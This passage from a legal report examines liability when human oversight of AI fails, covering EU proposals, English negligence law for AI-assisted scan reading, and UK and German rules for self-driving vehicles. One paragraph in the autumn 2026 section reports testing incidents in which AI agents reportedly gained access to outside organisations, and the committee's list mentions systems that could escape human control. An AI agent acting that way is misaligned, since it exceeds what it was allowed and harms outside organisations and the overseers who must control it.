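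For providers of high-risk systems, the relevant breaches included failing to design the system for effective oversight. Suppose AI software controls an infusion pump, and a nurse sees that the dose is too high but cannot stop it because the provider designed the controls badly. The bad design probably allowed the overdose to continue, so a court could presume that it did. The patient would still have to prove that the overdose caused the injury.

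The scan case fits this presumption much less well. A confusing screen might lead the clinician to trust a low score, but the software would have scored the scan 5 even with a perfect screen. Article 4 linked the provider's fault to the AI's output, so it would have done little to help the patient link the screen to the clinician's decision.

Recital 15 went further and excluded cases in which a person assessed the situation and acted and the AI only gave information or advice. The Commission reasoned that the victim could trace the damage to that person's act, so proving causation would be no harder than in a case without AI.

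That is true of a claim against a clinician who carelessly signed "clear", but it doesn't help the patient show why the clinician did so. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. If AI advice causes that many errors, the human's decision does not fully explain them. The recital would have steered patients towards claims against the clinician and the hospital even when the company's design had encouraged the error.

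A patient might have avoided this problem by arguing that a clinician who always follows a cut-off has not made an assessment. But the patient would have needed evidence of the clinician's habits, and even a brief reading of the scan by the clinician would still have weakened the claim.

### Why the Commission withdrew it

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw its AI liability proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". The formal notice followed on 6 October (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). The announcement came just after US Vice President JD Vance criticised EU regulation of AI at a summit in Paris, but Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) notes that the proposal's prospects were already poor.

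Governments had shown little interest in the proposed AI Liability Directive, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*, and some people questioned whether it was necessary given that the Product Liability Directive would cover software. IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* reports that the technology industry was also pushing for simpler rules. Poland still wanted to continue work on the proposal while it chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* page.

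The proposed AI Liability Directive overlapped with the Product Liability Directive, which gives people injured by defective software disclosure and presumptions without requiring them to prove fault. The overlap is a good argument for withdrawing the proposal where such injuries are concerned, but a poor one where the victims are rejected job applicants or people harmed by a deployer's carelessness. The German MEP Axel Voss said in July 2024 that the two laws overlapped but left enough "loopholes" to justify continuing with the proposal.

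Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, argued that the directive would have led to fragmented rules across the EU, according to IPWatchdog's *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped* (2025). In 2022 the Commission had argued almost the opposite, warning that businesses and victims would face 27 different liability regimes without EU action. Virkkunen's argument had some merit because the proposal set only minimum rules and left each country to define fault, but withdrawing it did not make national laws any more alike.

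For cases of failed oversight, the loss of the disclosure rule in Article 3 probably matters more than the loss of the presumption of causation in Article 4. The presumption would have been awkward to use whenever a human made the final decision, while claimants could have used the disclosure rule to show how little time that human had.

Some critics wanted a different law. *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (2025), a study for the European Parliament by the legal scholar Andrea Bertolini, recommended strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator liable to the victim. In its 2022 proposal, the Commission had promised to review after five years whether strict liability, combined with compulsory insurance, was needed. Consumer groups supported that combination in the Commission's consultation, but most businesses that responded thought strict liability was disproportionate.

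### The renewed calls in autumn 2026

After the withdrawal, the Commission was to consider whether to propose something else, according to Freshfields' *Artificial Intelligence Liability Directive*. In September 2026 Bauer wrote that there was no proposal for a successor.

Incidents involving AI agents have since revived the debate. Jahangir reports that the Commission is looking into cases in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly gained access to outside organisations during testing. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance nonprofit, told Jahangir that several MEPs, including Voss, Kim van Sparrentak and Brando Benifei, see gaps in the law. Voss has also criticised the Commission's enforcement of the AI Act. Virkkunen maintains that the Act is enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents.

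The testing incidents fall largely outside the Product Liability Directive, which covers products only once a company has put them on the market or into service. If an agent damaged a business's systems, the business could not claim under the directive anyway, because only natural persons can. It would have to prove fault under national law, perhaps against a foreign company that held nearly all the evidence.

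## Compensation under UK law when oversight fails

If a hospital in England uses scan software and a patient's tumour goes unnoticed, the patient would probably have to prove negligence, because the EU directive does not apply and the UK's own strict liability law barely covers software. The patient must show a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and a foreseeable loss resulting from the breach.

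Few cases about AI have reached the English courts. The fullest guide to how judges might decide such cases is a legal statement from the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group backed by the Ministry of Justice. Lavy, Munden and colleagues' *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* explains how existing law applies when nobody meant to cause the harm, and concludes that the law is flexible enough to cope. The Taskforce published the final version on 7 July 2026 after consulting on a draft, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement does not bind the courts, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will find it persuasive.

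### What a careful reviewer must do

A&O Shearman's *AI liability* notes, using the Taskforce's radiology example, that the clinician owes the patient a duty of care with or without the software. The dispute would be about what that duty required. Under the *Bolam* test (1957), professionals are not negligent if a responsible body of their profession would have done the same. The House of Lords added in *Bolitho* (1997) that this body of opinion must stand up to logical analysis. So even if the clinician's experts testified that many radiologists only glanced at low-scoring scans, the clinician could still lose, because a court might find no good reason to think the practice safe.

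English courts have already considered negligence in mass cancer screening. In *Penney* (1999), screeners in Kent had passed three women's cervical smears as normal, and the women later developed cancer. Everyone accepted that careful screeners miss some cases, but the experts agreed that a screener should pass a slide as normal only with absolute confidence. The Court of Appeal upheld a finding of negligence because these slides should have raised doubt. By that standard, an AI score of 5 out of 100 would be a weak defence for someone who marked a scan with a visible shadow as clear.

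The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce thinks that a professional who doesn't oversee an AI system's output at all is likely to be negligent. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) adds that professionals who don't understand a tool well enough will struggle to show that they used it with reasonable care. How much oversight is enough depends on the profession, the task and the situation, and a court would hear expert evidence about it.

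A heavy workload helps a clinician's defence only up to a point, because courts consider working conditions but set the standard of care by the job and make no allowance for inexperience. A clinician with 120 scans to read in eight hours has four minutes for each. If a careful radiologist could easily miss a tumour in that time, the clinician may not have been negligent in missing it, but may have been negligent in not telling anyone that the list was unsafe. The hospital that set the list would then be the better defendant.

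### Following or overriding the software

No English judgment settles whether it is legally safer to follow the software or override it. The answer probably depends on the direction of the error.

| Software's score | Clinician's decision | What went wrong | Clinician's likely position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Clear | Missed tumour | Defensible if a careful reader could have missed it, weak if the clinician relied on the score alone |
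| High | Clear | Missed tumour | Weak without a good reason for dismissing the warning |
| Low | Recall | Unnecessary tests | Usually strong, since caution is easy to justify |
| High | Recall | Unnecessary tests | Very strong |

A clinician takes the greatest legal risk by clearing a high-scoring scan, because the hospital's records would show that the software flagged it and the clinician dismissed the warning. A clinician who followed a low score can at least argue that it was reasonable to rely on a well-tested tool, even though its output was wrong. Clyde & Co expects defendants to argue this, and if the argument succeeds, the claim against the clinician fails.

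A clinician mainly worried about being sued would therefore recall everyone the software flags. That would protect the clinician, but nobody would check for false alarms.

Clinicians will face more pressure to follow the software as it improves. The Taskforce suggests that a radiologist could be negligent for not using an AI system that is good at finding tumours. Clyde & Co accepts that this may be hard to reconcile with the demand for human oversight, particularly where the software is more accurate than the clinician. Under *Bolam*, a clinician can still disagree with the software for a sound reason, and a written note of that reason would help in court. For chatbots, Clyde & Co recommends that clinicians also record why they agreed with the output. If a radiologist did the same for 120 scans a day, at 30 seconds each, it would take an hour.

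### Claims against the hospital

The patient would usually sue the NHS trust that runs the hospital. If the trust employs the clinician, it is vicariously liable for the clinician's negligence. Whittaker explains in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* that nobody can be vicariously liable for the AI itself, because it is not a legal person.

The patient could also argue that the trust itself was careless, for instance by giving one clinician 120 scans a day or buying software without checking how well it worked. In *Bull* (1989), the Court of Appeal held a health authority liable because its system for summoning a doctor to a difficult birth had failed. This kind of claim focuses on how the hospital organised the work, so the patient does not have to prove that the clinician was at fault.

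Hospitals also owe their patients a non-delegable duty, so they remain answerable for care they hand over to others. Mishcon de Reya reports that the Taskforce added this point after the consultation. The Taskforce considers that a trust could be liable for a fault in an outside company's diagnostic tool even if the trust had taken all reasonable steps to keep patients safe.

That would help the patient greatly, but it may go further than the case law. In *Woodland* (2013), which concerned a pupil injured in a swimming lesson run by a contractor, the Supreme Court treated the non-delegable duty as a duty to ensure that whoever does the work takes care. Properly tested software can still miss a tumour. If neither the company nor the clinician was careless, the trust could argue that it is not liable.

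### Claims against the software company

In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), the case that founded the modern law of negligence, a woman sued a manufacturer after falling ill from drinking ginger beer from a bottle that she said contained a snail. Lord Atkin held that manufacturers owe a duty to consumers if they intend their products to reach them with no reasonable possibility of anyone examining them on the way. A clinician who reads every scan that an AI system analyses provides this kind of examination, so human oversight can weaken a patient's claim against the company that made the system.

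The Taskforce's test allows for this. The developer of a specialised tool may owe the patient a duty if it knew, or should have known, that errors were likely, would be difficult for radiologists to detect and would cause harm. The developer's duty therefore depends partly on how well oversight works. After experiments such as the mammogram study, a developer would find it hard to claim that it did not know the risk.

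The Taskforce cites a Canadian case, *Hollis v Dow Corning* (1995), on how liability can be split between a doctor and a supplier (Mandagere, 2026, *You could be liable for not using AI*). The manufacturer in that case had not adequately warned surgeons that its breast implants could rupture. A software company that knew its product missed one kind of tumour and did not tell hospitals would be in a similar position.

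Proving a breach may be harder. Mandagere explains that a claim could fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the failure difficult to predict. With machine learning, the court would probably look at what data the company used and how it tested the results. A&O Shearman notes the Taskforce's suggestion that a developer is more likely to have taken on a duty if it has previously issued updates to deal with risks. Although this seems to penalise responsible companies, A&O Shearman points out that stopping updates would make both an injury and a finding of carelessness more likely.

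If the company built its product on another firm's general-purpose model, that firm is unlikely to owe the patient a duty of care, because it could hardly foresee every use of the model.

A company would not escape liability by removing human oversight. Freshfields quotes the Taskforce's conclusion that a developer or deployer is "highly likely" to be liable for harm an AI system causes autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much depends on how closely someone supervised the system, or should have. In *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, Pinsent Masons takes this to mean that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable. This undermines the argument that a human must be in the loop so that someone can be held responsible. However, the Taskforce accepts that courts may have difficulty with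 the most autonomous systems unless the law develops.

### Proving that the mistake caused the loss

Even if the clinician should have recalled the patient, the patient must show that earlier treatment would probably have led to a better result. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless, which delayed his cancer treatment by about nine months. The delay reduced his chance of surviving for ten years without the disease from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two, because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. If prompt treatment would have given the scan patient a 70% chance of a cure, and a cure is no longer possible, the court can award compensation for the whole loss. If the chance was 45%, the patient gets nothing for losing it, but could still claim for any extra pain or treatment.

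Claims about workload have a similar problem. Suppose clinicians find 80 of every 100 tumours when they read 60 scans a day, but only 65 when they read 120. The longer list causes 15 of the 35 misses, so the probability that workload caused any particular miss is about 43%, which is less than the court requires. The hospital's decision has harmed 15 people, but none of them could prove it from these figures alone.

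The courts sometimes relax the normal test for causation. Suppose the company carelessly set the threshold, the hospital carelessly overloaded the clinician and a contractor carelessly set up the screen, and any two of these mistakes would have been enough for the tumour to go unnoticed. Each defendant could say that the patient would have been harmed even without its mistake. The Taskforce sees no reason in principle why a court could not hold each of them liable for making a "material contribution" to the damage. Courts have gone further in asbestos cases, where science could not identify which exposure caused the disease, but nobody knows whether they would do the same for AI.

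Missing records can also help the patient. In *Keefe* (2010), an employer had failed to measure the noise on its ships, and the Court of Appeal held that a judge should view the claimant's evidence benevolently when the defendant's breach has made proof difficult. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce would extend this approach to a developer that should have recorded a system's inputs, or a professional who should have recorded their decision on whether an output was reliable.

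The patient's claim against the company would be stronger if the clinician had always followed the score. If the clinician recalled everyone who scored 50 or more, a correct score would almost certainly have led to a recall. The same habit would be damaging evidence in a claim against the clinician.

Negligence law readily covers physical injury but seldom purely economic loss between strangers. A loan applicant whom a bank wrongly rejected would usually have a better claim under the UK GDPR than in negligence, provided the bank had breached the UK GDPR.

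### Dividing the cost

If several parties are liable for the same damage, the patient can recover full compensation from any one of them. Under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, whoever pays can claim a share from the others. The court sets a share that is "just and equitable" given each party's responsibility for the damage. If the trust pays the patient £200,000 and the court puts the company's share at 40%, the company owes the trust £80,000. Judges weigh both blame and causal effect, so they could consider who set the threshold and who set the workload.

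But the trust can claim a contribution only from someone who was also liable to the patient. If the company owed the patient no duty, or took reasonable care, the trust gets nothing from it under the 1978 Act, even if the software's low score led to the miss.

A contract can change who bears these losses. Clyde & Co advises hospitals to obtain robust indemnities, under which the supplier promises to cover them. A supplier with more bargaining power may insist that the hospital indemnify it instead. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 prevents a business from excluding its liability for negligently injuring someone, but businesses can still agree which of them will ultimately pay. A&O Shearman calls application developers and deployers the "squeezed middle", since they may be liable to people downstream and unable to pass the cost to the firms that supplied their AI.

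### Whether clinicians become liability sinks

For clinicians employed by the NHS, the trust pays any compensation through a scheme that NHS bodies fund together, and NHS policy is not to recover the money from the clinician. On compensation, therefore, Porter and colleagues' worry about overseers becoming "liability sinks" is mostly misplaced for these clinicians.

An employer that pays compensation for harm caused by an employee has a legal right to recover it from that employee. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), a lorry driver had injured his father, who worked for the same company, and the House of Lords held that the driver had to reimburse what the employer had paid. Insurers later agreed not to enforce this right unless there was collusion or wilful misconduct. Vicarious liability does not normally cover independent contractors, so a self-employed radiologist has less protection and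 needs insurance or other professional cover.

Discrimination law comes closer to creating a liability sink. Under the Equality Act 2010, a recruiter who discriminates at work can be personally liable alongside the employer. The employer has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent the discrimination, but the recruiter can remain liable even then. An employer that trained its recruiters thoroughly to look for bias in a CV-sorting tool might therefore escape liability, leaving the recruiter who approved the tool's biased results liable. But the recruiter has a defence if they reasonably relied on the employer's statement that the decision was lawful.

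Under vicarious liability, the trust pays for the clinician's negligence, so a claim can damage the clinician's reputation even if it costs them no money. The trust can also discipline or dismiss them. The General Medical Council (GMC), which regulates doctors, can seek to have them suspended or struck off, whether or not anyone claims compensation.

In the worst cases, the clinician could face prosecution for gross negligence manslaughter. The optometrist Honey Rose failed to notice signs of a dangerous build-up of fluid in images of a boy's eyes, and he died five months later. The Court of Appeal quashed her conviction in 2017, holding that the serious and obvious risk of death had to be foreseeable from what she knew at the time, not from what she would have known if she had examined the images properly. Oddly, this means that a clinician who signed off a scan without looking at it might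 be harder to convict than one who saw a shadow on it and ignored it.

An employer's failings may do little to protect an individual, as the case of Hadiza Bawa-Garba shows. In 2011 a six-year-old boy in her care died of sepsis in a Leicester hospital that was short of staff, and a computer failure had delayed test results that day. A jury convicted her of gross negligence manslaughter in 2015. In January 2018 the GMC persuaded the High Court to strike her off, but the Court of Appeal reversed the decision that August. The case did not involve AI, but a clinician overseeing faulty software could be in much the same position. The trust would compensate the family, but the clinician could still lose their career.

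### Software and the Consumer Protection Act

Under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, the patient would not have to prove that the company was careless, but the Act defines a product as goods or electricity. Whittaker reports the Taskforce's view that software on its own is unlikely to count as goods. The patient could claim for a defect if the company sold a scanner with the software built in, but probably not if the hospital used identical software through the cloud.

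A Court of Appeal judge made a similar distinction in 1996, saying that a disk carrying a program could be goods but the program itself could not. The distinction makes little sense for a patient, who suffers the same harm however the hospital obtained the software. It also affects the hospital, which must prove that the company was negligent before it can claim a contribution, because the company is not strictly liable to the patient.

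The terms of reference for the Law Commission's review describe the 1987 Act as "no longer fit for purpose". In its current consultation, the Commission provisionally proposes to define software and AI systems as products, whether the customer buys a device or downloads a file. It also proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases where evidence is exceptionally difficult to obtain. Victims would have up to 25 years to claim for harm that takes a long time to appear.

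These changes would bring UK law much closer to the EU directive. The patient would no longer have to show that the company should have foreseen how easily clinicians miss its software's errors. The court would still have to decide whether software that depends on a clinician's constant attention is as safe as people are entitled to expect. The Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and Parliament would then have to pass legislation, so the reforms are unlikely to help anyone harmed in the next year or two.

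### The Joint Committee's recommendations

The Joint Committee on Human Rights is much less satisfied with existing law than the Taskforce. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten evidence sessions before publishing its report on 14 September 2026. The Committee lists the limits of human oversight and uncertain legal liability among the problems with current protections.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights concludes in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026) that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful human involvement. The committee wants Parliament to strengthen and clarify the UK GDPR's rules on automated decisions. This would support the regulator's view of managers who only glance at rejected candidates.

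The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the laws that could cover AI apply mainly once a system is in use, which leaves responsibility with its users instead of its designers. Regulators have no power to test systems before release or to block dangerous ones. The committee objects to developers passing liability to deployers because it thinks whoever is best able to prevent harm should be responsible for preventing it.

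This is a sensible principle, but it would not make the developer liable for everything. The developer can test its software on scans from many hospitals, so it is better placed to discover that the software misses one kind of tumour. However, it cannot stop a manager from giving one clinician 120 scans a day.

Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, counts 20 formal recommendations among the committee's 59 findings. The main ones are:

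- an AI Bill that places heavier duties on higher-risk systems and gives effect to the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which the UK has signed but not ratified;
- due diligence by everyone in the supply chain, depending on their role and the seriousness of the risk;
- approval in advance for systems that pose a high risk to human rights;
- a ban on some uses, such as inferring people's emotions, and on very powerful systems that could escape human control;
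- a duty to tell people when AI with significant effects is in use, and to explain what it is for;
- an independent regulator with the power to punish companies that break the rules.

Most of these are duties that apply before harm occurs. They could prevent some injuries, but whether victims could claim compensation for a breach would depend on the Bill's wording, and the committee did not draft one. A company that had skipped its due diligence would at least find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

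The Taskforce and the committee disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The Taskforce considered how a court would decide a claim, and left out data protection and public authorities' use of AI. The committee was also concerned with people who never bring a claim because they do not know that AI affected them. The Taskforce's statement still leaves uncertainties that need government action, according to *AI liability clarified but gaps remain* in Solicitors Journal.

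The government promised legislation on the most powerful AI models in July 2024 but had not introduced a dedicated AI Bill by the time the committee reported. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the AI minister said in February 2026 that liability under existing legislation was the same for AI as for other statistical methods. A later report from another committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists "liability and redress" among ten gaps in the regulation of AI.

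## Automated vehicles: responsibility that changes with the human's role

Parliament has already passed rules for self-driving vehicles that make responsibility depend on what the human is doing. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* covers Great Britain and follows a four-year review by the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland. Most of it is not yet in force. The Act distinguishes a person who has to watch the road from one who only has to take over when the vehicle signals them to. The second person cannot be prosecuted for how the vehicle drives itself.

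### Who is responsible in each setup

The transport secretary can authorise a vehicle only if it passes the Act's "self-driving test". To pass, the vehicle must be able to travel safely and legally, in the places and conditions the authorisation covers, while nobody controls it or monitors it "with a view to immediate intervention". A car that is safe only while an attentive person watches the road fails the test, so Uber's test car in Tempe would have failed.

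Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, usually a company, which takes responsibility for how the vehicle drives. This entity must be competent and financially sound, and its name goes on a public register. Some vehicles will need a responsible person on board, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. This person sits where they could take control but does not control the vehicle while it drives itself. If a vehicle can travel without such a person, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems such as a breakdown.

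| Setup | Who is responsible for the driving | What the person on board must do |
|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance | The human driver | Watch the road and be ready to step in at any moment |
| Self-driving with a user-in-charge | The authorised self-driving entity | Stay fit to drive and take over on demand |
| Self-driving without a user-in-charge | The authorised self-driving entity, with a licensed operator overseeing the journey | Nothing, as a passenger |

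An operator's staff may also help vehicles from a control room, for example by identifying an object in the road. The Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), a call for evidence, states that this advice should not be safety-critical and that the driving system should keep final responsibility. It also invites views on how many vehicles one assistant should support at once, a workload question similar to the hospital's with its scans.

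If a vehicle driving itself does something that would be an offence for a human driver, regulators can fine the authorised entity, order it to put things right or suspend the authorisation, but the entity cannot be convicted of dangerous driving. Companies commit a separate criminal offence if they withhold safety information or give false information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is badly hurt. A fatal crash could therefore end without any conviction for the driving itself. Some victims' families will find that hard to accept, but the alternative is to convict a person whom the law allowed to look away from the road.

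### A journey with a handover

Suppose the government has authorised a car to drive itself on motorways. On the way to the motorway, its owner has all the usual responsibilities of a driver. Once there, the owner switches on the self-driving feature and becomes the user-in-charge. If the car then speeds or cuts in front of a lorry, the owner has not committed a driving offence.

At 9:40:00 the car approaches its exit, where the authorisation ends, and issues a transition demand, a signal that the user-in-charge must take control within a set time, called the transition period. If that period is ten seconds, the car must keep driving safely and legally until 9:40:10, and the user-in-charge remains immune until then, or until they take over if that is sooner.

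If the owner takes the wheel at 9:40:06, they are the driver again. They keep their immunity for an offence that results from what the car did earlier, unless it also results from their driving below the standard of a careful and competent driver after taking over. For example, if the car hands over at 85 mph, the owner is not guilty of speeding while slowing down sensibly.

If the owner has not taken over by 9:40:10, the car must give a further alert, and the immunity ends. The car must still deal safely with the lack of a response, for example by stopping. An owner who ignored the demand may be liable for an offence that the stop involves, such as obstructing the road. But if the car instead swerves across two lanes, in breach of its authorisation requirements, the owner keeps the immunity.

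In a criminal trial, the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the owner to prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. If they argue instead that the car dealt unsafely with the missed handover, they need only produce enough evidence to raise the issue. The prosecution must then disprove that claim beyond reasonable doubt.

### What the immunity covers

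The immunity applies to any offence "arising from the way in which a vehicle is driven", including its use of signals and lights. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024) confirm that this includes the most serious offences in the Road Traffic Act 1988, such as causing death by dangerous driving. It also covers speeding, running a red light and conduct that leads to a penalty charge. There are four exceptions:

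- driving after the transition period has ended, unless the vehicle breaches its duty to deal safely with the missed handover;
- the position of a parked or stopped vehicle that the user-in-charge has chosen to leave;
- unpaid tolls and charges, such as London's congestion charge;
- driving outside the authorised places or conditions because the user-in-charge tampered with the equipment, or knew that someone else had.

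The user-in-charge also keeps the duties that do not concern the driving itself. They need a licence, must be within the alcohol and drug limits, and must stay awake in the driving seat. They must make sure the vehicle is insured and roadworthy, any load is secure and children wear seat belts. They may watch the car's built-in screen, which switches off when the car issues a transition demand, but may not use a mobile phone. They commit a separate offence if they climb into the back while the car is driving itself.

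Apart from responding to a transition demand, a person can do all of this without watching the road. That makes the role much more realistic than constant monitoring.

### The insurer pays first

Whether or not the immunity applies, the *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the insurer liable to compensate victims when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. If the car hits a cyclist whose losses come to £100,000, the insurer must pay that amount even if nobody was careless. If the cyclist was 20% to blame, the insurer pays £80,000.

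The insurer can then claim from anyone else who was liable to the cyclist, such as the manufacturer of a defective car. The insurer is better placed than the cyclist to bring that claim because it can afford experts and may have seen the same fault in other crashes. It also avoids much of the difficulty the patient faced under the Consumer Protection Act, because a car is clearly a product.

The user-in-charge can also claim for their own injuries, unless the accident was wholly due to their negligence in letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate. A policy may exclude claims by an insured person who made prohibited changes to the software, or who failed to install an update that they knew, or should have known, was critical for safety. The insurer would still pay the cyclist, but could recover the money from that person to the extent the policy allows.

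One insurance policy has to cover both the human's driving and the system's. A cyclist hit during a handover therefore claims against the same policy even if it is disputed who was driving, although they must prove the human was careless if the human was driving. The dispute matters more to the person in the driving seat, who can claim for their own injuries if the system was driving. If they were driving and caused the crash, an ordinary policy will not cover those injuries.

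### What is in force, and the 2026 pilots

The 2018 Act has been in force since April 2021, but it covers only vehicles that the government has listed as able to drive themselves safely. The government's *Automated Vehicles Act implementation programme* aims to implement the 2024 Act in 2027. The Department for Transport has said this will be in the second half of the year, according to Auto Express' *Driverless cars won't get UK green light until 2027*. Both Houses of Parliament must approve a statement of safety principles before the government can authorise any vehicle, and the consultation on a draft closed only in September.

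Some parts of the Act started earlier. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that rules on permits for automated passenger services took effect on 15 May 2026, and that operators could apply to join a pilot scheme from 22 May. From 7 January 2027, companies may not use words such as "self-driving" and "driverless" to market a vehicle to the public unless the government has authorised or listed it. This should help drivers who might otherwise think an assistance system lets them stop watching the road.

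In September, Uber and the British company Wayve launched London's first self-driving taxi service, with a driver ready to intervene (Associated Press, *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets*, 2026). The cars operate under ordinary private hire licences, which legally require a human (Popa, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, 2026). Nobody had yet used the new permits. In October, London still had no fully driverless passenger service. That month, the London Assembly Transport Committee questioned whether the findings of safety studies from US cities would hold for London's roads (*Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?*, 2026).

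The people in Uber's London cars are therefore legally drivers and do not have the immunity of a user-in-charge. They have to supervise a system in which they rarely have to intervene. The 2024 Act would not change their legal position until the government authorised the cars.

### Germany's drivers, keepers and technical supervisors

Germany has had rules on automated driving since 2017. They first covered Level 3 systems, which drive the car in some conditions but need a person to take over when they reach their limits. Under section 1a of the Road Traffic Act, as published by Haufe, the person who switches the system on remains the driver, even while not steering. Drivers may turn their attention away from the road, but must take over without delay if the system requests it or if it is obvious that the conditions for using it no longer exist. According to a Deutscher Bundestag paper, "without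 delay" means without culpable hesitation, which a court has to judge case by case.

This protects the driver less than the British approach does. A German driver who is reading emails may have to notice that something is obviously wrong even if the car has issued no warning. The British user-in-charge only has to respond to the demand, and has an express immunity until then.

Since 2021 German law has also allowed driverless vehicles in approved operating areas. A natural person must act as technical supervisor and be able to intervene in an emergency, according to Luther's *Sondernewsletter Autonomes Fahren*. Whereas Britain makes a licensed operator responsible for overseeing the journey, Germany assigns the task to an identifiable human. The supervisor could end up taking the blame, especially if an employer gave them too many vehicles to follow. As one safeguard, the vehicle must be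 able to put itself into a safe state, such as by stopping at the roadside.

Victims do not have to show that the supervisor made a mistake, because the vehicle's keeper, usually its owner, is strictly liable for harm the vehicle causes. Compulsory insurance covers that liability. The German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, concludes in *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) that keeping this rule leaves accident victims fully protected. It sees the division of responsibility between insurers and manufacturers as the larger unsolved problem. Kleemann and Arzt write in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen" Fahren in Deutschland* (2021) that the law mainly suits commercial fleets, because it gives keepers duties that a private owner could hardly meet.

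Germany offers little evidence about how well handovers work. Mercedes-Benz and BMW both had approval for Level 3 systems, but announced in early 2026 that they would stop offering them because of high costs and low demand.

### Why the division suits cars better than scans

Four features of driving make it easier to move responsibility between the human and the company. The other uses of AI lack some or all of them.

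| Feature | Automated vehicles | Hiring and lending | Reading scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| A defined task | Traffic law already defines most mistakes | An employer or bank may never learn whether a rejected applicant would have done well | Later tests can often show whether a tumour was there |
| Authorisation before use | The government must authorise the vehicle | Providers will mostly assess their own systems under the EU AI Act | Outside bodies assess many devices, but this does not relieve the clinician of responsibility |
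| Logged handovers | Planned records show when the system was driving | There is often no clear handover to log | Records may show the score and the signature, but not how one affected the other |
| Compulsory insurance | Yes, and it covers the system's driving | Not for harm to applicants | Clinicians need cover for negligence, but this does not pay for a miss that was nobody's fault |

The government is considering whether to make companies keep the vehicle records needed for insurance claims for 39 months. That would cover the three years in which an injured person can normally sue, plus three months to retrieve the data. The AI Act's minimum for a deployer's logs is only six months.

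The handover is the hardest feature to reproduce elsewhere. At any moment, either the human or the system is driving the car, whereas a clinician and the software both contribute to the same diagnosis. The 2024 Act does not divide responsibility for this kind of shared control. If a car only assists its driver, the driver remains responsible for all the driving. A clinician who signs every scan is in much the same position, so copying the Act into medicine would not protect them. Copying it could help if the software cleared low-scoring scans on its own and the company accepted responsibility for the results.

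### Whether people can take over in time

A user-in-charge may have been watching a film for half an hour when the car issues a transition demand. They must then work out where the other vehicles are and what the problem is. 39 Essex Chambers' *The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024* describes the interplay between automation and human control as one of the most concerning road safety aspects of these vehicles, because someone who is not driving is less aware and less able to retake control safely.

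The Act does not fix the length of the transition period. A UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires at least ten seconds, in which a car at 70 mph covers about 313 metres. Porter and colleagues object to takeovers in under ten seconds, so this minimum only just avoids their objection. A newer draft UN regulation sets no minimum and leaves the manufacturer to justify the period it chooses.

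The British rules require the car to cope if nobody responds, so the human should not be the last safeguard against a crash. But the government has to secure this only as far as it considers "reasonably practicable". A person who responds quickly and makes a mistake may also be worse off than one who waits. The owner who takes the wheel after six seconds loses the remaining four seconds of immunity and may not yet understand the traffic.

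Much would then depend on how a court applied the standard of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". The standard is fair if those circumstances include having just looked up from a screen that the law allowed the owner to watch. But if the court compares the owner with someone who had been watching the road throughout, the handover could create a new moral crumple zone.

Manufacturers also have a reason to program cars to issue demands early and often, since each one can move responsibility to the user. A demand ends the immunity only if it complies with the authorisation requirements, so those requirements need to rule out unnecessary demands. Regulators could compare how often different car models issue demands.

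People who rarely drive may also get out of practice, as Bainbridge's work suggests. In a call for evidence that closed on 5 March 2026, the Department for Transport asked whether users-in-charge should have special training and how safely people resume driving. Simmons & Simmons noted in late July that the government had not yet published a response.

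## Proposals for matching liability to the human's actual control

A rule that bases liability on control has to divide responsibility for a shared mistake in AI-assisted diagnosis, because there is no handover of control like the one between a self-driving car and its driver. Proposals range from better guidance on setting up oversight to new rules on proof, defences and penalties.

### Six suggestions for designers and regulators

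Chiodo and colleagues end their paper with six suggestions for people who design or regulate human-in-the-loop setups:

- define which type of setup the system uses, and aim for more than trivial monitoring if possible;
- build the human into the whole process instead of bolting oversight on to an existing workflow;
- write guidelines on meaningful oversight that distinguish between the types of setup;
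- expect only what the human is competent to do;
- stop humans from becoming moral crumple zones that protect machines;
- understand the trade-off between legal clarity and technical explainability, and take a more nuanced approach to liability.

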